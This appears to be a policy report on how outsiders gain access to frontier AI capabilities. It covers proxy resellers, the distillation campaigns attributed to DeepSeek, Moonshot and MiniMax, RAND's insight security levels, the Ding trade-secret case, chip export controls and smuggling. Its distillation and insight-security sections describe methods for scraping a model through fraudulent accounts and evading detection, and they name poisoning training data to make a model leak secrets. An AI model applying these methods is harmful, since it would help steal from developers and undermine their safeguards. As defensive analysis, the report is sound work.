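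Closing accounts is less effective against a reseller. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but proxy services resell access to these customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI call these proxies "transfer stations" and say that Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

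If an account lasts L days on average and the actor needs R days to replace it, the actor has access for L / (L + R) of the time. With invented values of L = 10 and R = 1, that is 91%. Catching accounts twice as quickly reduces access only to 83%, while identity checks that lengthen the replacement time to ten days reduce it to 50%. A reseller with thousands of accounts in reserve can replace a banned one almost immediately, so its customers may never notice the ban.

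Restricting a model to chosen testers doesn't close this route either. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced a limited test of it. Anthropic had held the model back because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and the group's purposes did not include hacking. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

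The demonstration makes the report credible, though not certain. If the report is right, the restriction delayed this group by less than a day. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If so, a leak at one company helped outsiders reach another company's model.

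### The accusations of 2026

A distiller also needs accounts, but uses them to collect training material. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting it from Claude without permission.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills the company targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
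| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made about 1% of the exchanges. Together the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges per account. An ordinary customer could make that many in a few months, so a developer checking one account at a time might see nothing odd.

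Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

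In September the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and to campaigns against GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

China's commerce ministry responded the next day, calling the charges groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. But the agencies had already accepted that the technique was legitimate. They had complained about disguised access and broken terms of use, and defending distillation in general doesn't address either.

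Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a July meeting in Chengdu where US Commerce Department officials raised the matter. According to an American official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal.

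### How much of a model comes across

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 16 billion tokens from Claude. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so the collected answers can't replace the initial training. A distiller needs its own capable model to start from.

Reuters reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used a second OpenAI model to translate the answers, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained an existing Alibaba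 model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

A distiller can also use a stronger model to grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do this against set criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a problem and training favours those that score well. If a strong model does the scoring, the student learns from its own attempts and could in principle become better at the task than it would by copying.

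The evidence from the developers and agencies doesn't show how much distillation helps. The most useful test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the American model's answers, and compare the results skill by skill. Anthropic's post contains no such comparison. The agencies claim that distillation significantly shortens development, but their summary gives no figure in months.

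A distiller still has to wait for its teacher model to be released. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. But the wait may be short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Slowing a distiller down

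The time needed to collect a set of answers is

Days to collect = exchanges needed / (accounts × exchanges per account per day)

With 20,000 accounts making 50 exchanges a day each, a distiller could collect 13 million exchanges in 13 days. Halving the daily limit would extend that to 26 days and inconvenience every heavy user. Identity checks that left the distiller with only 1,000 accounts would extend it to 260 days. Apart from the 13 million, these figures are illustrative. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it says fraudsters exploited most.

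A developer can also look for patterns across accounts. A single request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out. Anthropic has built programs to recognise these patterns and shares what it finds with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing matters because a distiller can go elsewhere. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some campaigns switch automatically to another pathway when a provider blocks one.

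Another approach is to make a model's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Anthropic was still developing this in February 2026. The agencies say some distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so the benefit may not last.

Slowing collection may delay the finished copy by less than the added collection time, because the distiller can collect answers while its own base model is still training. If that training takes six months, stretching collection from 13 days to 260, or about eight and a half months, delays the copy by only two and a half months. Early detection could help more. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, while there was still time to interrupt the work, though closing the accounts then would not have recovered the answers already collected.

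Governments have so far used publicity and diplomacy more than law against distillation itself. In November 2026, the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to Reuters. Anthropic argues that such restrictions also limit distillation, because a distiller needs chips to distil at scale.

### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

Unlike a distiller, who learns what an existing model can do, someone who obtains the developer's methods learns how to make the next one. Those methods are compact, and they are hard to guard because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who uses them, whereas weights can be kept on a few servers. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, could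 leak in a conversation at a party.

Their report, which RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 kinds of attack in the nine categories RAND had used for weights. Six are new:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation;
- obtaining it from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- doing the same from inside;
- reading over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away.

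Any of the first five might be enough to steal an idea, though they would rarely be enough to steal a terabyte of weights. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference. They also thought even an amateur could exploit what former employees know.

Rivals can sometimes copy a capability without a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once such a model was on sale, rivals could see that the idea worked and set about reproducing it. Other methods leave no visible trace in the product, so secrecy can protect them for longer.

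The historical rate of progress gives a rough value for a stolen method. If general progress halves the compute needed every eight months, a method that divides it by g saves the thief

Months saved = 8 × log₂(g)

A method that cuts the compute needed by 30% (g = 1.43) saves the thief about four months. This assumes that compute is what limits the thief, and that the thief would otherwise have kept up with general progress. If another laboratory publishes the same method after two months, the thief gains at most two months.

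### Five levels for secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. Each level includes the measures of the level below it and of the matching level for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private versions of AI tools for internal tests; intrusion detection |
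| ISL2 | Most professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; formal exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with their own lists of authorised people; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption that separates compartments; strict limits on foreign travel; no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere |
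| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated sites, no remote work, and nobody in more than one top compartment; housing on site |

A compartment is a body of knowledge that only certain people may see. In an invented example, 40 people work on a method with four parts, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief. If all 40 know the whole method, there is a 33% chance that at least one would give it away. If ten people know each part and nobody knows more than one, the thief needs a helper in all four groups, and the chance that every group contains one is about one in 12,000.

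However, the chance that at least one part leaks is still 33%, so compartments help least when a single part is valuable by itself. They also interfere with research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects. An AI assistant that has read all of the company's code can also undermine them by answering questions from someone cleared for only part of it.

The experts agreed on the lower levels and on the importance of compartments. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Most experts from intelligence backgrounds considered these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. Whether they are may depend on how long a secret will stay valuable, since ISL5 buildings take years to prepare and some methods keep their advantage for only weeks.

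### The Ding case

The clearest recent prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 1,000 of them according to prosecutors. The files described Google's AI chips, a networking component, and software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding had taken know-how for building the machines that train models, which would not have given him a model to run.

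In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Zhisuan would still have needed the chips and the money to replicate the platform. That December, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

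In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found the evidence insufficient to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions remained, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low.

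Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the US government also sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft (OFAC, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). One of the four is MiraclePlus, a start-up investor. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding, but MiraclePlus denies having invested (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

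All of this came too late to stop the copying. Prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, at least 19 months after the first upload, and the sanctions came more than four years after that upload. Sanctions may make it harder to turn stolen know-how into a business. Punishment may deter the next employee, but only modestly if the sentence is about a year and the secret is worth a fortune.

A limit on outbound data would not have helped much either. Prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages, and 2,000 pages of plain text at 3,000 characters each come to six megabytes. RAND's suggested SL3 allowance of one gigabyte a month for each researcher who works with weights would let that much out in less than five hours.

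### Waiting for a rival to publish

An actor with no accounts, recruits or stolen documents can wait for an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures how long an outsider must wait for a particular capability.

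If open-weight models matched five skills after one, two, three, four and ten months, the average lag would be four months. But a defender would have only one month to prepare for the first skill and ten for the last. If open-weight models had not yet matched the fifth skill, its lag would be unknown, and an analyst who left it out would report an average of two and a half months. The missing skill might well be both the most dangerous of the five and the one the average misrepresents most.

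Distillation probably makes the lags more uneven. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding and tool use, so the lag in those skills may shrink while other lags stay the same. A defender should measure the lag separately for each capability it wants to withhold, ideally by testing each new open-weight model on the whole task instead of on short exercises.

The institute also measures the lag from the closed model's release, not from the end of training. If the developer used the model internally for three months before releasing it, a lag of four to seven months means that outsiders waited seven to ten. If a developer never releases its best model, the lag between public models is a poor measure of how far behind outsiders are.

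Only the publisher can decide to hold back an open-weight release, although its government may be able to influence that decision. Other developers have some indirect control. For example, Moonshot publishes its models' weights. If it depends on Claude's answers to finish a model on time, Anthropic could delay the release by blocking Moonshot's accounts. That would delay everyone waiting to download the model, including criminals who don't do any distillation themselves.

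### Developing a model independently

Independent development is the slowest of the five routes for most actors, and it is barely feasible without a very large number of chips. But it is the only route that lets an outsider overtake the leader, because an outsider can only borrow, copy or download a model that someone else has already built. A developer can do little to slow a rival's own research except keep its methods secret, so that the rival has to rediscover them. The supply of chips is largely up to governments.

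The five routes are hard to separate in practice because a company can train its own base model, improve it with distilled answers, and use methods it has read about or learned from people it hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite reportedly using about a tenth of the compute and budget. They attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models.

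The more a country's progress depends on other people's models, the more a developer can slow it. If distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, as the American agencies claim, cutting off their accounts should set them back considerably. The Associated Press reports that the Chinese commerce ministry instead credits long-term basic research and investment. If the ministry is right, cutting off accounts would achieve little. One way to find out would be to follow a company that has lost its access. If its next models fall further behind on the skills it had been copying but keep pace on the others, the agencies are probably closer to the truth.

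## Slowing training and large-scale use by limiting compute

Someone who steals, distils or downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and someone who wants to train one needs far more of them. Governments can make those chips scarce, which can postpone an outsider's next training run and limit how many copies of an existing model the outsider runs and how fast they work. A rule that has one of these effects may barely have the other.

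### A later model, or fewer copies of one

The time a training run takes is

Training time = operations needed / (number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. With a tenth of the chips, a three-month run takes two and a half years. A company would probably train a smaller model instead, so a shortage may show up as a weaker model that arrives on time.

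Producing one answer with a finished model takes far fewer operations than training it, but the total grows with use. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that a developer with more chips can run more copies, or faster ones, and so keep an advantage over an opponent whose model is about as good. The same chips can usually both train and run models, so a company short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

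Suppose two actors have the same open-weight model, which needs a cluster of 64 chips, as Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Each cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second in total. One actor wants brief advice and asks 50 questions a day, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. The other wants 5,000 agents working day and night, at an average of 4 tokens a second each. (All these figures except the cluster size are invented.)

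| Chips available | One person seeking advice | 5,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 640 | Needs 25 seconds of one cluster's time a day | All work at full speed |
| 64 | No difference | 500 work at full speed, or all at a tenth of it; a two-week job takes 20 weeks |
| Fewer than 64 | Must rent a cluster briefly or use a smaller model | Must rent ten clusters or use a smaller model |

Cutting the supply of chips by 90% delays the agents' operator by 18 weeks but makes no difference to the person seeking advice. Even with no chips, that person could rent the little computing time they need, which would be cheap and hard to notice. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, was much closer to the operator's case.

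### Buying, tracking, renting and making chips

Export licences are the main tool for limiting compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a licence before November 2026 to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that the requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

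In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the US government takes a 25% fee and that the policy covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The rule published in the Federal Register also requires buyers to screen remote users and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment.

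Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in late February that Nvidia had still sold none there after sales were permitted. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, describes a hearing on 14 July as the first official confirmation that shipments had begun. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

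Location checks are meant to expose chip smuggling, which evades export licensing. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* describes a 2025 bill that would require advanced chips to verify their location before export. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that Nvidia now requires certain cloud companies outside the US to use software that can show auditors where its processors are. Although a location check can reveal that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, it can't detect someone in China remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

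For years, renting chips abroad was the biggest legal gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in those countries. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered chips abroad if a Chinese company was their main remote user.

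A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes cloud companies' customer checks part of export control. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group and also covers customers who rent chips to train models for a Chinese company. If the data centre's operator can't provide enough information about its customers and their owners, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese access.

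The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 16-bit precision and an assumed utilisation of 40%, those chips would need nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. Pilz and colleagues say GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than that. If frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since then, a run on today's scale would take centuries. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than it restricts running a finished model. The 5,000 agents in the example need 640 chips, so their operator could rent enough for all of them without reaching the limit.

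A Chinese company that can't buy or rent American chips can turn to domestic ones. US export licences don't cover those, so the United States tries to control the machines that make them. Eastland reports that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits on silicon, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Domestic production is a slow way round the controls, because a chip factory takes years to build and perfect. But this route is also hard to close, because tighter export licences give Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

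### American rules in December 2026

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the other parts of the November rule, including licence requirements for more countries and limits on chip factories. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer, which makes it harder for a restricted company to have its designs made abroad.

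Three further measures were close to becoming law in early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes them as additions to the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
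| Licences for advanced chips going to China | Case-by-case review up to the level of the H200 | In force |
| Limit on renting to Chinese companies | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | Covers countries that chips might pass through, with some exceptions | In force |
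| Export control on model weights | Would have required a licence to export some weights | Repealed, never enforced |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales to China of Blackwell chips, a generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months; also limits remote access | Not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks on exported chips | Not yet law |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Not yet law |

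The limit on renting is unclear in two ways. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that data centres already providing a "significant volume" of computing power must obtain a licence by the February deadline, but the rule doesn't expressly define the phrase. It also doesn't make clear whether a data centre must add together the computing power it rents to separate Chinese customers.

### How well the controls work in practice

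Enforcement has become much tougher, judging by the penalties. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* puts the total at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Kessler, the head of BIS, called the earlier penalties "anemic" in his testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). However, these totals cover every kind of controlled export, and one settlement with Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, accounts for $95 million of the 2025 figure.

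Large quantities of chips have also got through. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025, more than the total penalties BIS reported for that year. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 10,000 chips. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

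Nobody knows the total scale of chip smuggling. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that it "is going on" (Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*). Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office as citing reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into another network, authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

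BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their users in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all after shipment. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. At the February hearing, a member of Congress said that only 11 officers did such checks overseas. If there were also 11 in fiscal 2025, each averaged nearly 150 checks that year, or about three a week, on goods of every kind. Checks can also fail. In the server case, the defendants allegedly deceived an inspector about equipment that was already in China.

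Kessler has asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and to pay for 370 more staff, because investigators have more leads than they can follow (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). But CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that the Commerce Department's own leaders held back smuggling cases. In International Business Times' *The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts* (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accuses Kessler of helping Nvidia get round the controls, which the department denies. If the insiders are right, extra investigators would produce more cases but might not stop more chips from being smuggled.

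### More actors catch up, and the leaders move on

Even controls without leaks would lose some of their effect each year, because a given capability gets cheaper to train. Pilz and colleagues divide the fall in cost into two parts. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more operations, and algorithms improve, so an operation contributes more to the model's performance. They write the relationship as

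performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time.

As a result, an actor can reach a given level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. An actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. The access effect spreads a capability to more and more actors, while the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

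Suppose a capability costs $4 billion to train today. If the price of computing power halves every two years and the number of operations needed halves every eight months, the cost falls about fourfold a year. A developer that can spend $1 billion on a training run gets the capability after one year, a company with $100 million after 2.7 years, and a group with $1 million after six. By the time the company gets there, the developer's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $40 billion to train today, ten times as much as the company's.

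Training costs have fallen at about this rate in the past. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image-recognition model to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

Chip controls can deny a restricted company better hardware, leaving it to rely mainly on better algorithms. They can also preserve the leaders' advantage in computing power while older capabilities spread. That advantage helps defenders if they can use the better model to repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them with an older one. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, but they warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model.

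The leaders' advantage can also shrink if further improvement stops being useful. Software could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later spending gained the leaders little and others could catch up. The model assumes at first that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption because frontier developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead, but stolen or published weights can eliminate that lead without the outsider training anything.

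### How quickly a shortage wears out

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, it is 1/gᵗ of the original amount after t years. An actor with only a tenth of the compute needed today can train the model once gᵗ reaches 10, so

Years to offset a tenfold shortage = ln 10 / ln g

The answer depends heavily on g, and published measurements differ. Pilz and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, who found that image-recognition algorithms cut the compute needed by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu, who extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months. For language models, it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives a g of 2.8, or roughly 3.

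| g per year | Basis | Years to offset a tenfold shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition to 2019 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 | Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition to 2022 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Language models to 2023, rounded up | 2.1 |
| 6 | Assumed | 1.3 |
| 16 | Assumed | 0.8 |

The rates of 6 and 16 are assumptions, but the effect of a shortage could fade that quickly even with slower progress in algorithms if the actor also acquires more chips. If g is 3 and the actor doubles its stock of chips each year, the combined rate is 6. If its stock grows fivefold a year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate frontier training compute does, the combined rate is 15.

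Two or three years is probably a reasonable central estimate for an actor whose supply of chips is fixed, though it could be well off for any particular capability. The cost of training a model to recognise pictures is a poor guide to the cost of training one that can plan an intrusion. An outsider may also miss methods that developers keep secret, which would lower its own g, or save compute by distilling a stronger model, which would raise it. Compute is an imperfect equivalent of the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, because the amount needed for a given capability falls by about two thirds a year.

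Smuggling shortens the wait further. At a g of 3, each doubling of an actor's chips shortens it by ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about seven and a half months. Smuggling in 10,000 chips shortens the wait by that much for a company that has 10,000, but by less than a week for a company that has a million.

A limit fixed in law also becomes looser as algorithms improve. The 750 chips that would need nearly 13 months to repeat a training run on GPT-4's scale could now match GPT-4's capabilities in about eight days, if the compute needed has kept halving every eight months since the model's release in March 2023. At a g of 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about fivefold during the 18 months for which the AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell sales. The Commerce Department would have to keep lowering its limits to hold a particular capability back, and each reduction would affect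 more ordinary customers.

### Have controls bought time or sped up substitution?

The smuggling cases are among the better evidence that the controls have left Chinese companies short of computing power. Buyers would have little reason to pay for billions of dollars' worth of diverted American servers if they could get equally good chips at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, but accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. This evidence doesn't show how many months the shortage has delayed Chinese AI development.

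Chatham House bases its case for substitution mainly on DeepSeek's cheap but competitive models, which it credits to better memory management and synthetic data. It sees the same pattern in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology. Developers who are short of compute have more reason to look for savings, and they can keep using any they find.

But DeepSeek may not be a clean example. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, a congressional committee concluded that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. If so, part of its success came from a failure of the controls. It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from the shortage, because American developers have been making their algorithms more efficient without one. And if DeepSeek publishes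 a more efficient method, companies with more chips can use it too.

The gap between the two countries' models doesn't show whether the controls are slowing training. With a g of 3, a tenfold shortage of compute would put Chinese developers about two years behind, but the 80,000 Hours transcript put the gap at six and a half months. The formula gives a gap that short only if the shortage is less than twofold. Smuggled and rented chips may have reduced the shortage that far. Or the shortage may be larger and distillation may have narrowed the gap, in which case the controls may still be slowing the developers' independent training.

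Controls can also delay a company at first but put it ahead later. Suppose they leave a company with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, and it responds by improving its algorithms fourfold a year instead of threefold. Better algorithms would then make up for the shortage at a fixed level of capability in 1.7 years instead of 2.1, so the controls would still delay the company. But its algorithmic advantage over the case without controls would grow by a third each year. After eight years, that advantage would fully offset the missing compute, and from then on the company would be ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A strong domestic chip industry would bring that date forward, while rivals who copied the company's methods would cancel much of its advantage over them.

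## Does AI development have a single observable bottleneck?

Chip controls appeal to governments partly because many of an outsider's options involve chips. If every AI project depended on one scarce input that others could monitor, a defender could guard that input and worry much less about theft, distillation and leaks by employees. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons in roughly this way, and several proposals for AI borrow their methods.

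### Five tests

From a defender's point of view, an ideal bottleneck would pass five tests:

- Every route to effective access needs it.
- Nothing else can readily take its place.
- The defender can see who has it and what they are doing with it.
- The defender can withhold it.
- The need for it will last.

An input can fail some of these tests and still be worth controlling, but each failure leaves a particular gap. For example, a defender who can withhold an input but can't see it won't know whether the controls are working.

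*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes an early and detailed case for governing AI through chips. It compares inputs by how easily a government can detect them, measure them and exclude people from them, and by how few suppliers there are. These are good criteria for judging whether an input can be observed and withheld, but someone trying to delay access by any route also needs to know whether every route needs the input, and for how long.

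### The nuclear comparison

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium meet these tests better than anything in AI. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and better engineering can reduce the amount only so far. Inspectors keep records of where the material is. Sastry and colleagues think such measures have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, though they note that North Korea built its capacity partly through illegal networks.

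Even so, control of the material does not give control of the whole project. In the case study by Brown and colleagues, buying uranium shortens a country's project from 260 weeks to 208. If a defender delays two of the buyer's tasks, the project takes 244 weeks, so the delays cancel 36 of the 52 weeks that the purchase saved.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways that make a bottleneck less useful. Each bomb contains fissile material, so a second bomb needs a second supply. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because they don't become part of the finished product. A trained model can be copied without further training, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

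Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing a model's weights. Information about weapon design has often not been enough for a country to build a nuclear weapon, whereas published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip training the model.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that civil and military nuclear programmes are fairly easy to tell apart, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. Nothing similar separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. The same model might help chemists design drugs or poisons, so a chip supplier can learn little about a customer's purpose from the order.

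An AI defender also has a different date to postpone for each capability, whereas a nuclear defender can concentrate on the date of the first weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance.

### How the inputs to AI compare

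The table applies the five tests to six inputs, with fissile material for comparison.

| Input | Does every route need it? | Is it hard to replace? | Can the defender see it? | Can the defender withhold it? | Will the need last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fissile material | Yes: every weapon contains some | Yes: nothing else works | Partly: inspectors can measure it, but a state may hide a plant | Mostly: few countries can make it | Yes: physics limits any saving |
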